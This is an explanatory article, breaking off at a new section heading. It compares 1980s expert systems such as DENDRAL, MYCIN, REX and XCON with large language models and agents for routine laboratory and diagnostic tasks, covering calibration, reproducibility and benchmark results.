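# Expert systems and large language models as tools for automating routine scientific work

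## How do rules, fitted formulas and language models automate a task?

Much laboratory work is routine, such as converting instrument readings into quantities, discarding bad readings, sorting records and filling in reports. Since the 1980s, laboratories have used expert systems for parts of this work. These are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to the facts of a case. Laboratories have also used simpler tools, such as scripts (saved programs that carry out an analysis step by step) and formulas fitted to data. Large language models (LLMs), which produce text or code after training on very large amounts of text, can now do many of the same jobs. A laboratory can give each case to the model directly or have the model write a program that handles the cases.

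These two uses of a language model differ a good deal in how far anyone can repeat or check the result. The small task of working out how much of a substance a water sample contains from an instrument reading shows why.

### A fitted line

Many instruments produce a signal, such as the amount of light a sample absorbs, that rises with concentration. To turn the signal into a concentration, an analyst first measures some standards, meaning solutions whose concentration is already known. Suppose standards of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 milligrams per litre (mg/L) read 0.01, 0.21, 0.41, 0.61 and 0.81. Each extra milligram adds 0.1 to the reading, and pure water still reads 0.01, so

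reading = 0.01 + 0.1 × concentration.

Readings from real standards scatter a little around the line, so analysts usually fit it by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the readings and the line. The slope is then Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)², where x is concentration, y is the reading and bars mark averages. Here the slope is 4.0 / 40 = 0.1, and the intercept is 0.41 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.01. Solving for concentration gives (reading − 0.01) / 0.1, so a sample with a reading of 0.51 contains 5 mg/L.

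This is a fitted procedure, a formula with a few numerical parameters that someone estimated from data and then fixed. It is fast and fits on a label stuck to the instrument. It also returns a number for any reading, including readings far from anything the analyst measured. The standards stop at 8 mg/L, and many detectors become less sensitive as a solution gets stronger. Suppose a sample reads 1.05, which the formula converts to 10.4 mg/L. The analyst then mixes the sample with an equal volume of pure water, and the mixture reads 0.61, which means 6 mg/L in the mixture and 12 mg/L in the original. The first result was 13% too low, and the formula's output gave no sign of the error.

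### Rules and the engine that applies them

The obvious fix is a rule: if a reading exceeds 0.81, reject it and ask for dilution. An expert system consists largely of such rules. *Guide to Expert System Building Tools for Microcomputers* (Dabrowski and Fong, 1991), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the working parts of an expert system. The knowledge base holds the rules, usually in the form IF condition THEN conclusion. A context file holds the facts about the current case. A program called the inference engine compares the rules with the facts and adds whatever follows to the context file.

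Because the rules are separate from the engine, a chemist can lower the cutoff from 0.81 to 0.75 without changing the rest of the program, and the same engine can run a different set of rules. But somebody has to keep the rules current. Polit warned in *R1 And Beyond*, an account of expert systems at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, that a system quickly becomes obsolete if nobody updates it.

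The engine earns its keep when one rule's conclusion is another rule's condition. Take three rules:

1. IF the reading exceeds 0.81, THEN the reading is out of range.
2. IF the reading is out of range AND some of the sample is left, THEN the sample is fit for dilution.
3. IF the sample is fit for dilution, THEN reject the reading and ask for dilution.

Forward chaining works from the facts towards a conclusion. Suppose the context file starts with two facts, a reading of 1.05 and some sample left. On the first pass, only rule 1's condition is met, so it "fires" and adds the fact that the reading is out of range. That fact completes the conditions of rule 2, which fires on the second pass. On the third pass, rule 3 fires and requests the dilution. If the reading had been 0.51, no rule would have fired and the program would have passed the number to the formula.

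Sometimes the conditions for several rules are met at once, and the engine needs a way to choose between them. In a worked example by Dabrowski and Fong, a system picks parts for a factory machine. One rule selects a motor for a cooled room, and another selects a different motor for a cooled room with noise limits. When both apply, the engine uses the second, on the principle that the rule with more conditions is more likely to fit the situation.

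Backward chaining works from a possible conclusion back to the facts that would support it. Here the engine's goal is to establish whether there is reason to ask for dilution. Rule 3 would establish that there is, provided the sample is fit for dilution, and Rule 2 would establish that it is fit, given two facts. Rule 1 supplies the first, since the context file contains a reading of 1.05. No rule supplies the second, so the program prompts the analyst to say whether any of the sample is left. If the answer is yes, the chain is complete. Dabrowski and Fong recommend this strategy for problems such as diagnosis, where the system has to choose among several candidate answers by testing each against the evidence. With hundreds of rules, many chains end without the facts they need, and the order in which the engine tries them starts to matter.

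Either way, the engine can keep a list of the rules that fired, and an expert system explains its conclusions by showing that list. The analyst sees that the call for dilution came from rule 3, which relied on rule 2, which relied on rule 1 and a reading of 1.05.

The three rules don't cover an out-of-range reading when no sample is left. No rule fires after rule 1, and a carelessly built program might send 1.05 to the formula and report 10.4 anyway. Someone has to foresee that case and write a rule for it.

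Rules are also poorly suited to numerical calculation. Dabrowski and Fong advise developers to pass heavy numerical work to an outside program in a language such as FORTRAN, and not to build an expert system where established computing methods can solve the whole problem. A developer following that advice would keep the calibration line as a formula and use rules to judge whether it applies. The older approach to laboratory work usually combines formulas and rules in this way.

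### What a language model does with the same reading

A language model generates text one token at a time and contains no list of rules that a chemist could edit. Tokens are words or pieces of words; Anthropic says they average about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. Given the five standards, the reading of 0.51 and a request for the concentration, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* describes the same loop. Many current models write out some working before they answer, and they generate it in the same way.

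A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. As the tutorial site Real Python explains, the software divides the scores by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities. For a token with score s and a temperature T,

probability = exp(s/T) / (the sum of exp(s/T) over all tokens).

In this invented example, the answer can be one of only two tokens, "5" with a score of 2 or "6" with a score of 0, though current models can do a sum this easy without difficulty. At a temperature of 1, the model produces "5" about 88% of the time. This rises to 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 73% at 2. In theory, as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%. Real Python warns that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output, and tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic are one reason.

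Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error when a request sets the temperature, though the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts the setting.

An agent is a language model that runs code, reads the result and decides its next step. Given the same file of standards and samples, an agent might write a few lines of Python to fit the line, run them, read an error message about a missing column, fix the code and report 5 mg/L. Python does the arithmetic, so 0.50 divided by 0.1 gives 5 on every run, but chance still affects which program the agent writes. *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) reports that the leading commercial assistants can both read data directly and write code for it, and that the model chooses between the two by criteria the vendors do not document. The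 model may therefore read the data directly for one request and write code when the same request is repeated.

### Three arrangements for one task

A laboratory that receives a batch of samples every day could use a language model in several ways. The model could read each sample's data and give an answer, which is known as having a model in the loop. An agent could write a new script for each batch. Or the model could write a single script, called a frozen script, which staff test, save under a version number and run unchanged from then on.

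| Arrangement | Can change between samples in a batch | Can change between batches | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads each sample | Method, arithmetic, wording | Method, arithmetic, wording | The instructions |
| New script for each batch | Only the data | The code, and with it the method | The instructions |
| Frozen script | Only the data | The data and, after a recalibration, the two numbers in the line | The code |

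The table applies to a laboratory that keeps using one version of the model. A new version from the provider would change the first two arrangements but not the frozen script.

A change of method between batches can be hard to spot. Suppose Monday's script fits the line as above, while Tuesday's forces it through zero, which sounds reasonable because no substance should mean no signal. Least squares then gives a slope of 12.2 / 120, or about 0.1017. For a reading of 0.51, the two scripts give 5.00 and 5.02 mg/L. For a weak sample that reads 0.06, Monday's script gives 0.50 mg/L and Tuesday's gives 0.59, which is 18% higher. Both scripts run without errors, and a reviewer who saw only one of them might well approve it. Tuesday's script may no longer exist by Friday. Pawlak and colleagues cite a tally of one developer's sessions with coding agents over eight months, in which about a quarter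 of the code, some 350,000 lines, was written once, run once and never saved.

One proposal is to have a language model write a script once and then reuse the script unchanged. In a demonstration, the task was to find which species had caused the most costly damage in 10,000 reports of aircraft striking wildlife. The model was given only a four-kilobyte description of the table's columns. It wrote a short program, which then ranked the species using the real data. A user can read the program and see, for instance, that it counts a blank cost as zero. When the next year's reports arrive in the same format, the program can run again without the model.

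*Compiled AI* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for business workflows, except that the saved program calls a language model for any step that requires interpretation, such as extracting facts from a clinician's notes. The model handles only that step, in a format set beforehand, so any variation enters at a known point. In a laboratory, a frozen script could do the calibration while a model read the technician's handwritten remarks about each sample.

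Saving the program lets people inspect, verify and reuse it. For this reason, *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in software translation, considers generated scripts more trustworthy than a model's direct output. However, *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that an agent can adapt to differences between cases, although the user pays for the whole procedure at every request. A saved script can handle an oddly formatted file only in the ways its author anticipated.

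### How to judge the result

Reliability here means how often the result is correct for the intended task. If a laboratory runs 1,000 samples of known concentration and 990 answers fall within the agreed tolerance, the method is 99% reliable on samples of that kind. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word differently, dividing reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and deliberately keeping it separate from accuracy. One of its consistency measures is (2p − 1)², where p is an agent's success rate over repeated runs of a task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. This is a sensible measure of consistency, but few laboratories would call an agent that always fails reliable.

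The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replication means collecting fresh data to see whether a finding holds up. Determinism is stricter than reproducibility, because a deterministic program must give identical output for identical input. The National Academies accept that some legitimate computations, such as those split across parallel processors, differ slightly from run to run.

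Auditability is how far an outsider can establish which steps and assumptions led to a result. For the calibration script, an outsider would want the code, the readings of the five standards and the software versions. The National Academies similarly ask researchers to supply the data, the method (ideally in a form others can run) and details of the computing environment.

A method can do well on the second and third of these tests and fail the first completely. Suppose the instrument drifts after the laboratory freezes its script, so that every solution reads 0.05 too high. A sample containing 5 mg/L now reads 0.56, and the script reports 5.5 mg/L, even on the hundredth run or on a colleague's computer. The dilution rule does not fire, because 0.56 is well under 0.81. This is a silent error, a mistake that leaves the program running and its output plausible.

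The same is true of mistakes in code. The National Academies observe that a second researcher who reruns faulty code will get consistent but incorrect results, though open code gives others a chance to find the fault. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that their own saved programs have this problem. A check on column names will stop the wildlife program if someone renames the cost column, but not if the airports begin to report costs in thousands of dollars. They note that writing fresh code for every batch might adapt to the new unit, but would make the work less reproducible.

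To catch the instrument's drift, the analyst includes a check solution of exactly 4 mg/L in each batch, because the code works as intended and rereading it would not reveal the fault. The solution should read 0.41, but it reads 0.46, which the script converts to 4.5 mg/L. A further rule can halt the batch whenever the result for the check solution is off by more than, say, 0.2 mg/L.

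## What did the expert systems of the 1980s achieve, and why were most abandoned?

The expert systems of the 1980s grew out of university research that began in 1965. That year, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started work at Stanford University on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and records how many it detects at each mass. Experienced chemists can often work out the molecule from its fragments, and DENDRAL's developers wrote down the rules of thumb those chemists use.

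The program first made a plan by using rules to search the spectrum for signs of particular chemical groups. One rule detected ketones, in which a group of one carbon atom and one oxygen atom, with a combined mass of 28, sits between two carbon chains. A ketone tends to break on one side or the other of this group, so its spectrum contains two fragments, each made of the group and one of the chains. Both fragments include the group, so their masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. For example, an unknown compound with the formula C8H16O and a mass of 128 might have strong peaks at 71 and 85, which add up to 156, or 128 + 28. If there are also peaks at 43 and 57, the masses of the bare chains, the rule infers a ketone with three carbons on one side of the group and four on the other.

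Next, the program generated every structure consistent with the formula and the plan. Thirty-three ketones have the formula C8H16O, but only eight have chains of three and four carbons. Finally, it tested the candidates by predicting a spectrum for each and ranking them by how well the predictions matched the real spectrum. For instance, a candidate with two straight chains should produce further fragments at 86 and 100, while one with a branched three-carbon chain and a straight four-carbon chain should produce only the one at 86.

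Chemists used DENDRAL and its successors to study natural products from plants and marine animals, organic acids in urine, and impurities in manufactured chemicals. The structure generator was also useful on its own, because a chemist who had already settled on a structure could use it to check whether any others fitted the same evidence.

### MYCIN and the infection specialists

Choosing an antibiotic is less clear-cut, because specialists may disagree about the right drug for the same patient. MYCIN, another Stanford program, recommended drugs for patients with bacterial infections. It combined its built-in medical knowledge with patient data that a physician typed in, and it could explain its recommendations on request (Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues, 1976).

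In an early test, Stanford specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases, but they knew they were judging a computer program. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a later test that removed this source of bias. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected ten patients with meningitis. MYCIN and nine human prescribers, including five specialists on the Stanford faculty, each chose a treatment for every patient. Eight experts on meningitis then judged the treatments without knowing who had chosen them or that one prescriber was a computer.

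The experts rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty specialists. Each prescriber received 80 judgments (eight experts on ten cases), so MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two judgments, 52 against 50. This is good evidence that the program was about as good as the specialists at this task, but no evidence that it was better. The study measured other doctors' opinions of the treatments. It could not measure whether MYCIN's advice cured people, because no patient received a treatment on its recommendation.

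MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, but others adopted its design. Wyatt, a medical informatics researcher, credits its developers with starting a wave of experiments in universities and companies in the early 1980s by releasing EMYCIN, a tool for building similar systems. According to the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, the text of a 1985–86 exhibit, industry was then using several hundred expert systems.

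### REX and routine regression

In *Artificial Intelligence Research in Statistics*, Gale and Pregibon (1984) reported that groups at Stanford, AT&T Bell Laboratories and the University of Edinburgh had built demonstration expert systems for statistics. Their own system at Bell Laboratories, REX (Regression Expert), guided users through regression, which means fitting a formula that relates one measured quantity to others. The calibration line in the previous section is a simple example.

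REX was for people with little statistical training. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics* (1986), which Gale edited, such people could not safely use the software of the time because they did not know how real data depart from textbook examples or what to do about it. A regression program will fit a straight line to almost any data, even when the relationship is curved.

Gale's 1987 review, *Statistical applications of artificial intelligence and knowledge engineering*, describes a session with REX. REX first asked a few questions, such as how thorough the analysis should be. It then took the data as given, assumed that a straight line and ordinary least squares would do, and tested those assumptions in a set order. It checked each variable for superficial problems, then whether the relationship was linear, and then the residuals, the gaps between the measurements and the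 fitted line. When an assumption failed, REX looked for a change to the data, the formula or the fitting method that would fix the problem. If it found one, it proposed the change to the user and offered graphs and a reason. The session ended when REX had dealt with every problem or reached one it could not acceptably fix. The user then received a four-page report in English.

To illustrate such a check with the calibration line, suppose the analyst adds a sixth standard of 12 mg/L, which reads only 1.05 because the detector is losing sensitivity. Least squares now gives a slope of about 0.089 and an intercept of about 0.044. From the weakest standard to the strongest, the residuals are −0.034, −0.011, +0.011, +0.034, +0.057 and −0.057. The signs go from negative to positive and back again, which suggests a curve, since random scatter would probably mix them more. A program with REX's strategy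 would try a remedy, perhaps adding a squared term to the formula, and would recommend it if the pattern disappeared.

A chemist might well leave out the sixth standard instead and dilute strong samples, because the detector has reached its limit. A program cannot infer this from the six pairs of numbers alone. REX contained knowledge about regression, but none about detectors or any other subject to which people apply regression.

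Gale compares the strategy to medical diagnosis, with failed assumptions as the diseases and changes to the analysis as the treatments. IF-THEN rules turned out to play a small part in REX. Most of its knowledge was in frames, which are records with labelled slots for items such as a test, a plot and a remedy. Gale came to regard the rules as a clumsy addition and used only frames in a later system.

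### Why REX did not spread

Gale acknowledged that REX's users had to know already that regression was the right technique and be willing to learn some statistical vocabulary. Gale thought it reasonable to expect many analysts to learn the vocabulary, but not managers or people who rarely used statistics. REX also controlled the order of the steps, because a program cannot easily infer from a statistician's commands what the statistician is trying to do. This suited beginners better than experts, but beginners could not gradually take over as they improved.

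In 1987, REX and the other systems Gale discussed under this heading had gone no further than demonstrating that the idea was feasible. None was ready for even a few friendly users. Gale still expected several commercial systems within ten years.

Four years later, Pregibon told a forum on statistical software what had gone wrong, in a talk that Peng (2013) quotes at length in *(Back to) The Future of Statistical Software #futureofstats*. REX had no real users, only statisticians who looked over Pregibon's shoulder, objected that they would have done the analysis differently and asked for more control. Non-statisticians who saw REX loved it and would have been happy with even less control. According to Pregibon, they only wanted answers and had no interest in the system itself. These reactions to demonstrations don't show whether REX would have reduced beginners' mistakes.

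Some of the resistance was professional. Critics told Pregibon that data analysis was an art and that nobody could automate it, although statisticians were happy to put the same expertise into textbooks. Peng guesses that this is because a textbook can stay somewhat abstract, whereas software has to be completely concrete.

Pregibon was more concerned that an analysis depends on its subject, as the detector example suggests, and found this context harder to put into software than the statistical methods. REX therefore covered only the steps that follow the decision to do a regression, and Pregibon conceded that statisticians probably do their most interesting work before that point. Checking residuals would not reveal that a client had brought the wrong question. One participant in the National Research Council's *Afternoon Discussion* (1991), a transcript from the same forum, observed that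 clients often do this, and Pregibon emphatically agreed.

### Other statistical systems

Several other systems took on the decisions that REX left to the user. STATPATH, which Portier and Lai described in 1983, chose a technique by asking the user a tree of yes-or-no questions. As Gale points out, a person who doesn't know enough statistics to choose a technique may not know enough to answer the questions. The user could reply "unknown", in which case STATPATH followed both branches, but five such replies in a row can turn one path into 32. Portier and Lai spent a long time wording the questions but still did not think a non-statistician would fully understand them.

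MUSE, which Dambroise built for the departments of a single industrial site, used questions that its users could answer. It examined the data, with some help from the user, to determine whether each column held categories, ranks or continuous measurements. It then matched the user's purpose against a stored list of the statistical tasks that people at the site performed, and selected a technique with suitable inputs and outputs. Gale considered it the first system that could choose a technique based on what a beginner can competently say. This was possible partly because MUSE was built on a narrow view of what an analysis involves.

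RX, which Robert Blum built at Stanford, did include knowledge of its subject. It used a network of a few hundred medical concepts to look for causal relationships in the records of 500 patients with lupus. To study whether a drug raised cholesterol, for example, it could search the network for other drugs and diseases that affect cholesterol and then allow for them in the study's design. But the medical knowledge served only one database, and RX would have needed a good deal more human work to handle another. It analyzed the data with an ordinary least-squares fit, without the checks that REX made.

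### XCON and the cost of upkeep

XCON, also known as R1, was used daily for years. John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it for Digital Equipment Corporation, which let customers choose each part of their computers. A typical system had about 90 components, and about a fifth of orders lacked something essential. Technical editors checked every order by hand, and Digital's attempts to automate the job with conventional programs had failed. XCON added the missing parts and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine.

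One rule described in McDermott's *R1* connects a disk drive with two ports to two controllers when the drive has no controller and two of the right type are free. The system fired rules 1,056 times for an average order.

In late 1979 Digital tested XCON on 50 recent orders. Six experts spent an hour or more checking each result and found 12 mistakes. Ten of these concerned details that the human editors did not normally work out. After McDermott and a Digital engineer fixed the faults, XCON configured the orders correctly. Digital put the program into service and expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon.

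*The Formative Years*, by McDermott, reports that plant staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders from May to the end of 1980. Not all of these problems were XCON's fault. They fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component descriptions, input errors and misunderstandings by the person reporting. On that basis, wrong or missing rules affected roughly 16% of orders. McDermott's explanation is that 50 orders were a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so a program could do well on them and still lack much of what it needed.

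Digital kept correcting and extending the rules. The counts below come from McDermott, Polit (who worked at Digital), and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | State of the system |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Configured simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Ready for the 50-order test |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten to remove duplication |
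| December 1980 | about 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covered every VAX-11 computer made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changed every year |

Much of this growth came from extending XCON to new tasks. Of the 350 rules the team added in the second half of 1980, only about 100 filled gaps that the problem reports had exposed. The others gave XCON new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets should stand in the customer's room.

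Even so, XCON took a lot of work to maintain. Changing half of its 6,200 rules each year meant about 60 changes a week, each of which could affect how other rules behaved. Getting XCON to the 50-order test had taken less than one person-year, but the group Digital set up to maintain it had 12 members. Those who edited the rules needed about three months to become proficient in the programming language. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To train enough maintainers, Digital created a 14-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

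Polit calls XCON an integral part of Digital's manufacturing but gives no figure for the money it saved. Soloway and colleagues report that by 1987 the program still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Digital had begun writing a successor in a new rule language, RIME, hoping it would be easier to maintain.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Developers had to get each rule from an expert before they could maintain it. Experts could do the work, but they could not list everything they took into account. Developers called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck because it limited how fast they could build a system, regardless of how fast they could program.

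XCON's experts, for example, swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant to two parts of the configuration task. McDermott believed them and wrote those parts as fixed routines, which are harder to extend than rules. The experts were wrong, and during the 1980 rewrite the team had to replace the routines with about 25 rules. McDermott had also guessed, after the first demonstration, that the program contained about half the knowledge it needed. But the number of rules then tripled in five months, because the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task.

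Letting the program make mistakes was an effective way to get rules from experts. McDermott ran XCON on real orders and showed the results to experts, who could usually identify what was wrong and say what they would have done. Each correction tended to remind them of related cases, so one conversation could yield several rules. But the method depends on mistakes and on experts with time to discuss them, and it reveals nothing about situations that have not yet come up.

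Building REX had required a statistical expert, Pregibon, and a knowledge engineer, Gale, who turned that expertise into a program. Gale's next system, Student, was an attempt to do without the knowledge engineer. A statistician would work through example analyses and answer questions, and Student would build the frames from them. It could do this because Gale had restricted it to data analysis and given it a model of how an analysis proceeds, with assumptions to test and remedies to try. Student was only partly developed in 1987.

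Gale also roughly estimated how much knowledge there was to encode. A good programmer could write about a million bits of program in a year. The literature of statistics filled perhaps 1,000 library shelves, each with 30 volumes of a million bits, so one programmer would need 30,000 years. This figure greatly overstates the work because much of a library is repetition, but Gale's conclusion that a consulting system would contain only a small part of statistics is hard to dispute.

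### Brittleness

An expert system that covers only part of a subject can still be useful if it stops when a case falls outside its knowledge. Many did not stop and were brittle, meaning that they worked well on the cases their developers had in mind but failed abruptly on others, often without warning. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) partly explains this brittleness. Systems such as MYCIN contained specialized knowledge for a single task, and their rules often did not state the limits of that knowledge.

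XCON's early floor plans were brittle in this way. The program assumed that every customer had an indefinitely long room, and it laid the cabinets out in a straight line. This did no harm for a short row of cabinets, but in a room with a corner or an awkward door, the cabinets had to stand elsewhere, and XCON could not work out the correct length for some of the cables between them. Its rules were true but left out the shape of the room, and the program could not detect that this mattered. The team fixed the problem by adding about 100 rules and having XCON prompt the user for the room's dimensions.

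Adding rules is the usual remedy, but it leads back to the bottleneck. Each repair covers one more situation that someone has recognized and leaves more rules to maintain.

### What became of them

In a telephone survey published in 1995, the management researcher Grandon Gill traced commercial expert systems from the early and mid-1980s. Most fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Gill found that the abandoned systems had generally not failed technically or economically. More often, users did not accept the system, its developers left, nobody managed the move from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed.

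These causes are organizational, but the technology made some of them more likely. If a program needs constant changes and only specially trained people can make them, it can fall out of use when two or three employees leave. Digital could afford a dozen people and its own training scheme, but a laboratory with one enthusiast could not. REX differs because it never became a product that an organization could abandon, and Pregibon's difficulty with context was technical.

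Some rule-based systems with roots in the 1980s are still in use, including DXplain, which suggests diagnoses to doctors, and Derek Nexus, which predicts toxicity from chemical structure.

Some of what REX was meant to do also survived in ordinary statistical software. At the 1991 forum, a participant from the US Army's test command mentioned two commercial packages, Data Desk and JMP, that let users ask for a sensible next step from any window. The packages did not try to run the whole analysis, so statisticians kept the control they had missed in REX. Pregibon replied that the vendors had probably understood this before he did, "which is why they were successful where I was not." William DuMouchel, another speaker, wanted vendors to go further and supply tools that let a company add its own expertise, because its staff knew what kind of data they usually had.

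## Given the same task, which is right more often?

DXplain is one of the few expert systems from the 1980s that researchers can still test against a language model. A doctor enters a patient's symptoms and test results, and the program returns a ranked list of diseases that could explain them. It dates from 1984, according to Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, and now links more than 2,680 diseases to more than 6,100 clinical findings.

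*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and Google's Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. As far as the researchers could tell, the cases were unpublished, so the models had probably not seen them in training. DXplain's developers had not used them to build the program. Each system gave 25 possible diagnoses per case, and the researchers checked whether the confirmed diagnosis was among them.

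| Cases out of 36 | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis listed, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| Diagnosis listed, without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| Diagnosis in the top five, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |
| Diagnosis in the top five, without laboratory results | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |

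With laboratory results, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in three more cases than GPT-4 and five more than Gemini. Without them, it led by five and six cases, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. The largest, six cases, had a p-value of 0.08, meaning two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. These 36 cases cannot establish the claim, made in the headline of Mass General Brigham's announcement, that the traditional systems outperform generative AI.

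DXplain also had human help because it cannot read prose. Three doctors marked the clinical findings in each case, and two researchers translated any finding marked by at least two of the doctors into the program's vocabulary. The language models received the text of the case. When the researchers entered only the findings that the doctors thought relevant, DXplain's score with laboratory results fell from 26 to 23, the same as GPT-4's.

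DXplain missed the diagnosis in nine cases no matter how the researchers entered the findings, although its knowledge base contained all 36 diseases. Some misses came from errors in the knowledge base. The profile of cryoglobulinemia, a blood disorder, lacked one relevant antibody, and the profile of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, weighted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. A maintainer can find and correct such errors one at a time, as Digital's staff did with XCON. In other cases the disease was rare and had vague symptoms such as fever and chills, for which DXplain favours common explanations. At least one of the two language models found the correct diagnosis in six of the nine cases.

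Feldman and colleagues ran this test in March 2024, so its models are out of date. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, most of them newer, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. They used 29 teaching cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work, and switched off web search and any optional reasoning setting. They did not test DXplain.

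All 21 models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had the full facts of a case, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. But they failed more than 80% of the time at the earlier step of listing the diseases worth considering, partly because a model got full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Feldman and colleagues looked for only one correct disease among 25, so the high failure rate doesn't mean that newer models would do worse than GPT-4 on the 36 cases. The teaching cases are also public and may have been in the models' training data, so the high success rate doesn't mean that they would beat DXplain.

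### Chemical names

Rule-based programs have a much clearer lead in reading chemical names. Chemists name molecules by rules published by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). In "2-chloropropanoic acid", for example, "propan" means a chain of three carbons, "oic acid" makes the first carbon part of an acid group, and "2-chloro" attaches a chlorine atom to the second. OPSIN, an open-source program, applies these rules to work out the structure from the name, and can write it in SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule in one line of text. The SMILES for 2-chloropropanoic acid is CC(Cl)C(=O)O.

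*SpecMol* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested OPSIN and several language models on converting the same 100 names into SMILES. OPSIN got 98% right, Gemini 3 Flash 33% and GPT-5 28%. The best language model was ChemDFM, a much smaller model trained for chemistry, which got 78%. Even with only 100 names, the 65-point gap between OPSIN and the best general-purpose model is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

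Some of the models' errors come from the notation. In SMILES, brackets mark branches and pairs of matching numbers show where a ring closes, so one misplaced character can describe a different molecule. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 to convert the names of 9,201 molecules, without tools and at a low reasoning setting. It got 43.7% right when answering in SMILES and 71.0% right when answering with a plain list of atoms and bonds. So in many cases GPT-5 could work out the structure but not write it correctly in SMILES. It still got 29% wrong with the plain list, although a newer model or a higher reasoning setting might do better.

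OPSIN's developers originally reported that it converted about 99% of names correctly and that 99.8% of the structures it produced were right. The first figure is lower because OPSIN returns nothing for some names. Users can therefore see most of its failures, whereas a language model that gets a name wrong usually returns a plausible structure.

In the same study, GPT-5 gave the correct name for a structure 43.5% of the time. The three researchers then had GPT-5.5 write a program for this task, NISPO (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026), which runs without the model. In a test on 103 million molecules, OPSIN converted 98.1% of NISPO's names back to the original structure, against 99.0% for names from Lexichem, an established commercial program. The test sets differ, so the gap between 43.5% and 98.1% is only a rough measure of the difference in accuracy. OPSIN also accepts some names that break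 IUPAC conventions, and NISPO often produces such names.

### NMR spectra

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra are harder to reduce to rules. The positions of the peaks in an NMR spectrum depend on the surroundings of each hydrogen or carbon atom in a molecule. Chemists can predict the peaks from its structure or, with more difficulty, work out the structure from the peaks.

Shen and colleagues compared language models with MestReNova, a commercial NMR program, at predicting peaks. For carbon, MestReNova's predictions scored 0.860 for similarity to the real spectra, while those of Kimi K2, the best general-purpose model, scored 0.564. For hydrogen, the two scored 0.741 and 0.738. A small language model that the researchers had trained on spectra beat MestReNova for hydrogen, scoring 0.827, but not for carbon, where it scored 0.714. The researchers suggest that hydrogen peaks involve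 subtle effects, such as interactions between neighbouring atoms, that fixed rules capture poorly.

Priessner, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing molecular structure elucidation with reasoning-capable LLMs*, studied the reverse task with 34 molecules. A fixed procedure ranked candidate structures by how much their predicted spectra differed from the observed one. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, then reordered the best candidates using the ranking, the spectra and a second model's notes on images of the molecules. The study therefore compared a fixed procedure alone with the same procedure plus language models.

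On clean, simulated spectra, the procedure ranked the right structure first for 29 molecules and DeepSeek-R1 for 32. When two false peaks were added, one of them from a common solvent, the procedure's score fell to 17 and DeepSeek-R1's to 29. On real spectra, the procedure scored 14 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.

A chemist could write a rule that deletes the solvent peak, because its position is well known. The other false peak was random, so no list of known contaminants would include it. But the model could only choose among the candidates that the procedure had shortlisted, so it gained little when the search started from a slightly wrong structure. With that start, the scores on real spectra were 7 and 8. In one case, the notes on the images led DeepSeek-R1 to prefer a candidate with a plausible story over one with a better numerical match.

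### Data in free text

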